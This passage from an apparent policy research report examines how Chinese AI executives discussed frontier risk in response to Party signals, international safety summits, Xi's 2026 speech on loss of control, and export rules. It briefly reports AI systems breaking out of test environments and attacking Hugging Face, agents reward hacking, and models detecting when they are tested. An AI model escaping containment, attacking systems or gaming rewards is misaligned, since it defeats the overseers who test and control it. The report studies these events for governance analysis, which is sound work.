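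The June 2024 remarks fit the pattern less well. Wang and Yang spoke in Beijing, and it is hard to see what either would gain abroad by mentioning extinction or a model's hidden intentions there. The subject of a meeting may explain what founders said better than the nationality of the audience does. Founders raised severe risk at meetings where scientists were already discussing it, and left it out when the subject was products or fundraising.

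### Why founders rarely warn

Chan's explanation is that Chinese companies lack computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe AI is still a long way from rapidly improving itself. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) likewise reports that for some engineers at top Chinese labs, the apocalypse "feels like a first-world problem". Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Mint that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating how AI affects society.

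Tang's and Lin's remarks at AGI-Next fit this explanation. Tang thought China's gap with the United States might be widening. Lin estimated that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and gave a Chinese company only a 20 percent chance of leading the world in three to five years. But the explanation does not fit Yang's views in 2024. He expected self-improving AI and some form of AGI within three years, and looked forward to their arrival.

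Politics is the other obvious explanation. In the New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), Vivian Wang asks why people in China are so optimistic about AI. In a KPMG survey, 69 percent of people in China said the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang points to the many free and useful products, national pride, and a government plan for AI to reach more than 70 percent of society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. She also suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

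The article quotes no founder of an AGI start-up, so it describes the climate in which founders speak rather than their own reasons. Its examples of censorship also concern accidents and jobs. If founders mainly feared the censors, they would probably avoid those subjects more than loss of control, which TC260 had included in an official document. But Chen Deli spoke bluntly about jobs at a government event. Other people in China have also expressed doubts about AI in public. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes experts who worry about hype, waste, labour and safety, though thinking AI is overhyped is different from warning that it will become too powerful.

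Founders may also trust the state to deal with a dangerous AI. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the reporter Lily Kuo imagines Beijing responding to a rogue system by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. This trust would be misplaced if an AI had already copied itself to computers abroad, but founders who share it have less reason to voice concern publicly. If that is why they are silent, we can infer little from their silence about how free they feel to speak.

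## Did international summits matter more than Party signals?

The start-up founders made their gravest remarks in March and June 2024. Between the two, in May, governments and AI companies met in Seoul for the second international AI summit, and Zhipu signed the safety commitments announced there. Foreign summits may therefore explain company leaders' talk of AI risk better than Party documents do. The two influences are hard to separate, because Chinese officials made some of their clearest statements about AI risk at meetings organised by foreigners.

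### From New York to Seoul

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain arranged it during its month as Council president, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the speakers. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, made his "stop button" remark there and said countries must make sure "risks beyond human control do not occur".

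In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) also said that leading technology firms should make clear who is responsible and "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". The Interim Measures, published the same month, contain no such duty. But Zhang was speaking about companies everywhere, and in the same speech he accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technology. A Chinese executive could easily have taken the warning as meant for American laboratories.

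In October 2023 the foreign ministry published China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The passages that MIRI quotes support talks on an international AI institution within the United Nations and encourage using AI technology to prevent AI risks. Two weeks later Britain held the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, which focused mainly on severe risks from the most capable models. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy, Singer and colleagues write. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, told the opening session that AI had to remain under human control, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

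Alibaba and Tencent published their long reports on frontier safety within three months of Bletchley, so the summit may have prompted them. The companies could also have been following OpenAI's work.

In Seoul, on 21 May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to set thresholds for severe risks. The Chinese government stayed out of the summit's main agreements. China is not among the signatories in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, it also did not join the ministers of 27 countries and the European Union who agreed the next day to work on shared risk thresholds. The ministers' examples of severe risks included AI that helps people acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human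 oversight.

### Paris and the founding of CnAISDA

China sent a much more senior delegate, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, to the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. He attended as Xi's special representative. China signed the final statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign. But Concordia AI notes that the statement mainly promoted AI development and that the summit produced no concrete safety protocols. Beijing's growing interest in the summits is therefore poor evidence of growing concern about severe risk, and may have had more to do with China's standing abroad.

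CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its AI safety institute, made its debut at a side event in Paris. The idea goes back to Bletchley, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. In June 2024, at a conference held by the Beijing Academy of AI, several Chinese panellists responded warmly to the idea of a Chinese counterpart after the American physicist Max Tegmark commented on the subject. The same month, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". The June events came before the Third Plenum, so the plenum cannot have started the effort, though it may have helped it.

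CnAISDA's eight founding members are universities, research institutes, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. None is a commercial AI developer, so CnAISDA's founding is not evidence of what company leaders thought. It does show how an idea from a summit changed when a Chinese institution adopted it, since CnAISDA, unlike Britain's institute, does not test advanced models.

The English and Chinese versions of the document CnAISDA handed out in Paris, both reproduced by Singer and colleagues, also differ. The English text refers to "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese mentions only early warning (进行预警). Both versions, which were addressed to foreign governments, include red lines and ways to curb the spread of dangerous models. That July, CAICT, one of CnAISDA's founding members, released revised commitments for Chinese companies under the network's name, and these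 include neither idea.

### What the Chinese commitments share with Seoul

The best evidence that summits had influence is the text seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The table compares the English version from China AI Industry Alliance (2024) with the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
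|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Across the AI life cycle | Across the whole development and deployment life cycle |
| Red teaming | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By experts, before a release or update; no severe threats named |
| Public information | Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses | Capabilities, limitations, "applicable fields" |
| Wider benefit | Help with "the world's greatest challenges" | Help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society" |
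| Thresholds for severe risk | Set them, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay below them | Missing |
| Safety framework | Publish one before the next summit | Missing |
| Unreleased model weights | Protect them from hackers and insiders | Missing |
| Flaws that outsiders find | Encourage people to look for and report them | Missing |
| Home government | Share details that are too sensitive to publish | Missing |
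| Open-source models | Missing | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
| Poisoned training data | Missing | Detect it and deal with it promptly |

Singer finds "sometimes identical language" in the two texts and concludes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese one. The row on wider benefit best supports his conclusion. Any sensible safety pledge would cover testing, but there is no obvious reason for one to include a promise to help solve society's problems. That shared promise was probably copied from one text into the other, or into both from a third.

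Chinese drafters could also have drawn on a third source, the voluntary promises that American companies made at the White House in July 2023, ten months before Seoul (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The identical phrases are short, and they are identical in English, so a translator who knew the Seoul text might have chosen its vocabulary for foreign readers.

The Chinese commitments may lack a clause about sharing information with the government because the organisers worked under the industry ministry and saw no need for one. The missing thresholds are more revealing, because Zhang, the Chinese ambassador, had asked for something similar, telling the Security Council that companies should avoid technologies with serious negative consequences. Seventeen months later, the organisers followed neither Zhang nor the summit on this point, and the commitments included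 no promise to hold back any model.

### Sixteen companies that signed at home

Singer writes that the people behind the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. Seven months later, sixteen others accepted a Chinese text from a body that the industry ministry guides. They seem to have been waiting for a sign of approval from Beijing.

However, the December commitments differed from the Seoul ones in content as well as organiser. A company could have stayed away from Seoul and signed in December either because it had been waiting for permission or because it disliked thresholds. Singer does not say which companies the organisers approached or how they responded.

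The cases of MiniMax and 01.AI somewhat strengthen the permission argument. Both joined the Seoul commitments only six weeks after signing the Chinese pledge. They accepted the thresholds, so the thresholds probably weren't what kept them from joining in May, if they were invited then. But they joined just before the Paris summit, on the same day as the American companies Nvidia and Magic, as MLex reported. The approaching summit may have mattered more than the Chinese pledge.

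Fourteen other companies had the same approval at home but did not join the Seoul list. If permission had been the only obstacle, more of them would probably have signed. The risk thresholds could have put some of them off, and a state-owned company such as China Mobile may not have wanted to make promises at a foreign summit.

Zhipu is the main counterexample to the view that companies needed a domestic signal. It signed the summit commitments eight weeks before the Third Plenum and seven months before a Chinese text existed. Its chief executive then discussed them at a conference in Beijing, so it was not hiding its signature from a domestic audience. Zhipu may have thought that earlier remarks by senior officials were enough, such as Li Qiang's remark about red lines at Davos. In March 2024, during the annual session of the legislature, Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed AI safety, including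 human control, among three things to ensure. These remarks were official signals too, but treating them as sufficient sets a much lower bar than requiring a Party decision, and any other company could have relied on them just as easily.

### Foreign ideas in Party language

Singer offers a way to combine the two explanations. He describes a pattern in which China prepares to accept an international idea by launching its own version in "Party-speak", the Party's approved vocabulary. He argues that an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if people can trace it to Chinese roots. The domestic version also lets officials present the international one as complementary to China's own position. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which appeared two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

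The December 2024 commitments fit this pattern fairly well. They came after Seoul and used familiar Party phrases, such as "high-quality development", in a foreign format. On 28 January 2025 Singer suggested that the December commitments could lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. Ten days later MiniMax and 01.AI were on the list. This supports his suggestion, though two out of sixteen is a modest result.

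His own example is less convincing. The Initiative covers much more than severe risks from frontier models, and it gives the United Nations a central role that Bletchley did not. Governments also prepare summit declarations in advance, so Chinese diplomats were probably working on both texts at once. The short gap suggests the two were coordinated but does not show that one made the other acceptable at home. The pattern is also loose enough to fit almost any order of events, except a Chinese company accepting a foreign text that has no Chinese version, as Zhipu did.

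Singer and colleagues attribute more influence to people than to wording. In their account, a small group of well-connected scientists and former officials met foreign colleagues at summits and dialogues, then adapted what they had learned to Chinese politics. The idea of CnAISDA may plausibly have come about this way. Founders could hear the same scientists in Beijing without going to a summit.

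### Customers, investors and reputation

A company may also talk about safety because it wants foreigners to trust it. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups that need investors. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had worked for Google and Microsoft, and would have known how foreigners would see a promise made alongside those companies.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign in Seoul, although they have far more customers abroad than 01.AI does. This suggests that foreign business was not the main reason for signing. The three companies may have thought that they were already well known enough, or that a promise about thresholds could become a liability.

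Some large companies chose to work on technical standards instead. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva-based body set up under a UN framework, released two standards on generative AI security. Baidu, iFlytek, Ant Group and Tencent helped write or review them, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Ant employees wrote most of the standard on large language models. The other standard includes five tests for "excessive agency", which are meant to stop an AI system from taking actions with unintended consequences. In September, Ant, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in further work on risks in the AI supply chain, such as data leaks and model tampering, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*.

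Standards like these help a company sell to cautious customers, and the April work did not depend on the Seoul summit or the plenum. The tests for excessive agency come close to the subject of loss of control, but they cover it as a product defect that engineers can check for. Foreign business therefore seems a good explanation for technical security work but a weak one for talk of extinction.

### Checking the explanations against the cases

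The explanations lead to different expectations in three situations.

| Main driver | A firm with no business abroad | A summit with no domestic echo | A domestic signal with no summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits | Discusses frontier risk once summits have made it a topic | Many companies respond | Companies keep to compliance language |
| Domestic signals | Responds like any other firm | Few companies respond | Companies take up the new subject |
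| Content from summits, permission from domestic bodies | Signs a Chinese text modelled on a foreign one | A few bold companies respond | Companies make general promises with little on frontier risk |
| Foreign business | Has little to say | Companies with customers abroad respond | Little changes |

No company in the sample has clearly stayed out of foreign markets. The two state-owned telecoms companies come closest, since they mostly serve Chinese customers. They signed the Chinese text but not the Seoul one. This is consistent with permission coming from domestic bodies, but state ownership would explain it equally well.

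The Seoul summit had almost no domestic follow-up in China. Beijing joined neither of its main government agreements, and no Chinese version of the company commitments appeared for seven months, during which no second Chinese company signed. But the heads of Baichuan and Moonshot AI made their blunt remarks only a month after Seoul, when the latest domestic signal, the draft national standard, had just dropped the long-term risks. Domestic backing seems to have mattered more for companies making a joint promise than for founders speaking on stage.

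Several domestic signals came before the first summit. The industry alliance's draft pledge of 2019 was fairly general, according to New America. In 2021, two years before Bletchley, the science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". No known wave of company warnings followed. Companies answered the Interim Measures of 2023 mainly with compliance language. This fits the view that domestic signals alone produce little talk of frontier risk, but models were also much weaker in 2021, and executives had less to warn about.

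The earliest warnings fit none of the four explanations well. Robin Li's caution about losing control of AI came in May 2023, before the Security Council meeting, the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley summit. That month, Chinese academics and industry leaders also joined foreign scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The release of ChatGPT six months earlier and GPT-4 two months earlier probably explains the timing better than diplomacy does.

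Summits and Party signals together best explain the joint commitments. The format came largely from abroad, and most companies signed only when a Chinese body asked them to. Summits and the scientists who attended them seem to have mattered more than Party decisions for what founders said in their own names, though the evidence is a few remarks from one spring.

Signing in Seoul had less effect on what companies did. The signatories had agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had published one. All twelve were among the twenty signatories, and none was Chinese. If nationality had made no difference, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight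 without a framework. By contrast, CAICT got eighteen companies to report on the Chinese commitments within months. CAICT asked for much less than the Seoul commitments required, but the companies would also have to deal with CAICT again.

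## What did companies say once Xi spoke of losing control of AI in 2026?

Most Chinese companies made joint promises about AI safety only when a Chinese body asked them to. But until 2026, no official signal from a high authority had named a precise danger. The Third Plenum and the Politburo spoke for the whole leadership but didn't specify which risks they meant, while TC260 described AI that seizes control in documents that companies could ignore. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping used the term "loss of control" (失控) in a public speech about AI. If signals from the top give company leaders more room to talk about risk, some should have spoken more frankly in the following months.

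It is hard to tell whether executives who talked about danger were following Xi. In the same summer, models from American labs broke into outside systems, Chinese models became much better at hacking, and Beijing began to consider controls on exporting them. Any of these could also have made executives talk about danger, but the kind of danger they mentioned may help distinguish their motives, since an executive following Xi would probably mention loss of control, while one worried about export rules would talk about cyberattacks.

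### What Xi said

Xi had warned of loss of control once before, at a Politburo study session in January 2026. He was then discussing future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who wrote for a DigiChina forum on the July speech. She knows of no earlier occasion when he applied the term to AI specifically. He gave the July speech as the opening keynote at WAIC, which he had never attended before. Outsiders had seen only summaries of his fullest earlier remarks on AI.

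Loss of control was a small part of the speech. Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", and he repeated his calls of April 2025 for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency response. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke divides his proposals into openness, safety, cultural diversity and global governance by consensus, and she thinks openness was central to all four. Xi told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). Moonshot AI had released its open-weight model Kimi K3 the day before the speech. A founder could therefore quote Xi at length without mentioning danger, much as the Party secretary of Zhejiang had in 2025 repeated only the part about growth.

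Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati thinks this may be a sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models. Loke translates the terms as "internal" and "external" risks, and thinks the distinction overlaps with Western concerns about misaligned models and misuse. Xi may instead have taken the terms from version 2.0 of TC260's framework, which already had categories called inherent and derivative risks. If so, "inherent" would also cover poisoned training data, and "secondary" would not mean misuse.

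### Different readings of the speech

The DigiChina contributors agreed that the speech mattered but disagreed about why. Arcesati doubted that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about AI with aims of its own. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had treated human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. In that sense, people could lose control of AI simply by relying on it too much.

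Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift, since leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks and Xi gave it a prominent place. She thought he did so because Chinese models were approaching the frontier and a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with other countries' concerns. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish, though she did not think Beijing was ready to give up open source. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, wrote mainly about China's appeal to developing countries.

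If Lu is right, talking about severe risk would show that a company agrees with the leadership. If Schaefer is right, it would make sense for a company to prepare for tests, which it can do without saying anything. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, noted that companies interpret the careful language officials use on stage and may benefit from aligning with it. That makes it harder to tell whether a founder who talks about risk feels freer to speak or is showing agreement with the leadership.

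### What the labs told visitors in July

Two of the field reports seem to contradict each other. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese labs treat safety as a compliance obligation and give little priority to loss of control. Developers told him the existing rules were already a burden. Paul Triolo, who had also attended the year before, saw a "major evolution in thinking" about safety. He recalls a leading safety researcher joking that he could have written Xi's remarks himself.

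Triolo and Graylin were mostly describing different people. Triolo's evidence comes largely from institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a system for testing models and agents throughout their development, and a Beijing group led by Zeng Yi was working on catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo says major developers joined workshops with these institutions, but he quotes no company leader on loss of control. He found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. Graylin also noticed growing interest in loss of control at some safety institutions. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and the difference between them resembles the gap between state-backed speakers and founders at WAIC in 2025.

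Graylin's finding is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the effect of Xi's speech, because no lab could have changed its priorities within days. It may also help explain why founders are quiet. His contacts were talking privately to a foreign visitor, and some complained about regulation, so they were not simply repeating official views. If loss of control seldom came up even in those conversations, a lack of interest may explain more of the public silence than fear does.

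Several developers did tell Graylin that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. They were arguing against American chip controls, which gave them a reason to stress the problem. But industry observers also told Reuters that many Chinese labs cannot afford extensive safety training and concentrate on capabilities, according to The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*.

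### What company leaders said afterwards

The frankest remark came from Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that he said at an event in Hong Kong in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". At the AGI-Next summit in January, his comments on risk had been mild and mostly about jobs. Between the two events, Xi gave his speech and Yao's focus moved from present harms to severe misuse. However, the events were in different cities, Yao was probably answering different questions, and he is an employee, not a founder.

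The evidence on founders is weaker. Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for international security, wrote that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu had both recently discussed AGI in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Emphasising safety evaluation is not the same as naming a danger, however. For Liang, speaking publicly would also be a striking change, since he had avoided public comment after R1. The centre was arguing that China and the United States were converging on safety, so it had reason to play up such remarks. It may also have been thinking of the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, which was not meant to be public.

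None of these remarks uses Xi's term or describes AI escaping human control. Chan's observation that Chinese founders do not warn of extinction also dates from September, two months after the speech. Founders may have said more in Chinese interviews that foreign journalists did not notice. But after Xi used the term, it was about as safe to use as it could be, and a prominent founder who used it would probably have attracted attention.

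### What companies did

Companies changed their products more than their language. Most of the changes concern hacking.

| Company | Public statement | Measure | Danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (August) | The open world needs an "open shield" | Held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks; alerted organisations to flaws in their systems | Cyberattack |
| Moonshot (October) | Aims not to release open weights that push hacking ability forward | Removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyberattack |
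| Tencent (November) | Yao's warning about cyber and biological harm | Reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before release | Cyberattack |
| Alibaba (by November) | None reported | Scaled back offensive abilities; kept the full weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private | Cyberattack, at least in part |
| ByteDance (by October) | None reported | Set up a safety department | Not specified |
| DeepSeek (by October) | None reported | Worked on reducing reward hacking by agents | Related to loss of control |

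The last two rows come from Concordia AI's newsletter. DeepSeek's work is the only measure in the table closely related to the loss of control Xi warned about. The company had already discussed reward hacking in its 2025 *Nature* paper.

Zhipu presented its delayed release as good news for defenders. It also launched a programme in which a GLM model scans open-source projects for bugs. When OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, because the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. Talking about security therefore also let Zhipu promote its product. But Axios reports that Zhipu also admitted, although this does not help sales, that it would be unable to control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

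It had reason to be careful. An evaluation by NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop working cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than those of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 did appear more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to prompts designed to get around its safeguards, but that resistance matters less when people run the model themselves.

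Moonshot chose to limit its new model's hacking ability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the text used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. Even if they are right, the filtered model kept about nine-tenths of the score and was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

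Moonshot's stated aim may matter more than the score. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is close to the kind of threshold missing from the Chinese commitments of December 2024. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave similar advice by video to a forum at WAIC in July, when he recommended sharing models that are not too dangerous and withholding those above a threshold of risk. But Moonshot's limit rises each time a competitor releases a model that is better at hacking, because Moonshot can then publish a more dangerous model without extending the frontier.

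It is less clear that Alibaba withheld its weights for safety reasons. Lab leaders told Graylin in July that Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models was a business decision. A company that sells access to a model earns more if customers cannot download it.

### The American calls for a slowdown

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave this some coverage, but the government did not respond, according to the Carnegie Endowment article *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he called for slowing down while using export controls to preserve America's lead over China.

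Officials and state media attacked the slowdown proposal within days. The foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". A *China Daily* editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, compared the proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. Analysts in the nationalist *Global Times* accused the Americans of wanting to contain China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026) and to protect their market dominance (*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). On 14 September, as these attacks began, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which warned of the recursive self-improvement that worried Amodei.

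From these signals, an executive could infer that he was free to discuss the danger but should be careful about endorsing an American remedy. Zhuang points out that officials mostly attacked how Amodei described China and only lightly criticized the idea of slowing down. A diplomat can use that distinction, but a founder who praised "pacing" that week would still have risked seeming to side with an essay that attacked the Communist Party.

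Only one reaction from inside a leading company is known. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on its V4.1 models rejected the idea because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He objected to who would control the technology and did not deny that it could be dangerous. The same article takes the 16 models that Chinese developers released in one month as a sign that they had no appetite for slowing down. They probably had none, but companies start building models months before releasing them, so the number of releases is weak evidence of how they responded to Amodei.

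Zhuang describes a sceptical mood among Chinese technical and policy people, who doubted both Amodei's motives and whether the plan could work. In private, some influential policy experts were interested in pacing. Public positions remained firmer. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in early December Chinese AI experts again rejected the American calls and argued for continued innovation alongside safety measures. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told *The Guardian* that China would not accept a slowdown on American companies' terms, but Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. The Greek site Enikos relayed both comments.

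Official hostility cannot fully explain why no prominent Chinese founder supported a slowdown. For about three months before 12 September, the idea was public and Beijing had not condemned it. Chinese companies were trying to catch up during those months, and a pause by everyone would have kept them behind.

### Other causes

New export rules most closely match what companies did. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to China's list of controlled technologies, 14 of them outright bans, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies had to register exports of all 40 immediately, although the list was only a draft. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws, the abilities that Moonshot and Tencent reduced. Chinese labs also earn a growing share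 of their revenue abroad, so they had a commercial reason to make their models easier to export.

The dates fit less well, because Zhipu held back its weights two months before the draft, and Moonshot must have begun filtering its training data before it had a finished model to announce in late October. Companies may have known what was coming. In July, Trivium China discussed on the Sinica Podcast reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter controls. Yet lab leaders told Graylin that month that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. He suggests that they may not have been informed, that officials disagreed, or that the planned restrictions were narrower than a general move away from open weights. The October draft best fits the last explanation, since Concordia AI concluded that it did not mean the end of open weights.

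Stronger models explain the timing of both the official and the company statements. In May, two months before Xi's speech, a speaker on ChinaTalk said that Beijing had changed its thinking about AI safety largely because the technology had advanced. Yao gave much the same reason for his warning. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If officials and engineers were watching the same models improve, they could have started talking about danger at about the same time without either following the other.

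The summer's incidents should have pushed companies to address loss of control. Chan writes that state media covered the attack on Hugging Face widely, and that a senior CAC official cited the American breakouts when he warned of "extreme loss of control". Moonshot's own Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Yet the safety measures Moonshot described in October were meant to make its next model less useful to hackers, and did not directly address a model that leaves its test environment on its own.

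Relations with the United States gave companies another reason to look responsible. In July American officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of an Anthropic model and threatened sanctions. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying Washington to remove them from its restriction lists. Limits on hacking could help all three companies. The official talks are a less likely cause. According to Concordia AI, Chinese experts discussing the new dialogue warned in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. A company that wanted to support the talks would therefore have had good reason to mention loss of control.

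The preference for dealing with misuse also predates Xi's speech. In May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Companies can address misuse with familiar methods, such as filtering data and testing how often a model succeeds at an attack, and then publish a score. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model would resist human control, especially now that some models can detect when they are being tested. A founder who raised loss of control would have to admit that his company could not tell how safe its product was.

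## How can one measure whether executives followed the signals?

Yao Shunyu of Tencent sounded more worried about AI in November 2026 than in January, and Xi spoke of losing control of AI in between. Two remarks by one man are not enough to show whether Xi's speech made the difference. A researcher would have to count many statements by many leaders, including statements that don't mention risk, and compare them with what people outside China said in the same months.

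No published study appears to have measured whether Chinese executives followed the signals. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a paper on how people make sense of AI, calls the body of large-scale research on AI discourse "relatively small", and the earlier studies it describes deal mostly with news coverage and academic journals. But research on related subjects offers usable methods and some warnings.

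### What researchers have counted so far

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐) and collected statements by officials and experts. They kept only statements that acknowledged serious risks, and they say their search was not meant to be systematic. None of the Chinese statements they quote comes from the head of a company. MIRI made a similar selection for its memo. Such collections show that some people voiced concern, but they can't be used to calculate what share of all statements did so. If the number of worried statements doubled, leaders might have become more worried, or they might have made twice as many statements about AI overall.

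Concordia AI reports that 10 of 133 forums at WAIC in 2023 were on safety and governance, compared with 15 of 107 in 2024, so their share rose from 7.5 to 14 percent. The 2024 conference opened eleven days before the Third Plenum, so the plenum's decision cannot explain the rise. The totals also reflect what organisers wanted to discuss, which may differ from what executives wanted to say.

Before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead. Concordia AI counted about seven papers a month on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. Most of the increase came before the plenum of July 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* had already found nearly 15 papers a month in the half-year before May 2024, so comparing only the two yearly figures could overstate the plenum's effect. Although papers had more than doubled, the same researchers counted fewer key research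 groups in May 2024 than in October 2023, 11 instead of 13, mainly because they had set a much higher bar for inclusion.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) comes closest to comparing Chinese and foreign leaders. It describes how eight companies and their leaders talked about extreme risk in summer and November 2025. In the summer, the institute found no such talk from DeepSeek or its leadership. By November, it found DeepSeek's researchers and policy staff engaging more with the subject. The institute uses words such as "regularly" and "rarely" and gives no counts.

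Without coding rules, even one organisation can reach different conclusions about the same company. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute thought Sam Altman of OpenAI had tempered his warnings. A month later, its *AI Safety Index* (2025) named OpenAI among the firms whose leaders had spoken more explicitly about existential risk. Both judgements are defensible, because Altman had written a fairly calm essay while OpenAI had called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic. A study would have to decide beforehand whether a company's text counts as its leader's words.

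The November comparison also includes the institute's own statement, which Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The start-up founders' bluntest remarks in interviews and speeches date from the first half of 2024, so a list without this signature would suggest that Zhang had since stopped speaking about AI risk. Because the whole record is a dozen remarks, one omission can change the findings this much.

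### How Chinese companies repeat political language

The largest relevant study of Chinese companies, *Firms’ Rhetorical Nationalism* (Yue, Zheng and Mao, 2024), measured how often companies used nationalist words in their annual reports. Yue and colleagues chose a few words by hand, trained a model to find others that appear in similar contexts, and removed irrelevant ones. This left 400 words on themes such as national revival and the role of companies in it. Across the 41,285 reports in the original analysis, the average score rose from 0.368 in 2000 to 0.725 in 2020. The researchers have since extended the data to about 61,800 report sections from 2000 to 2024.

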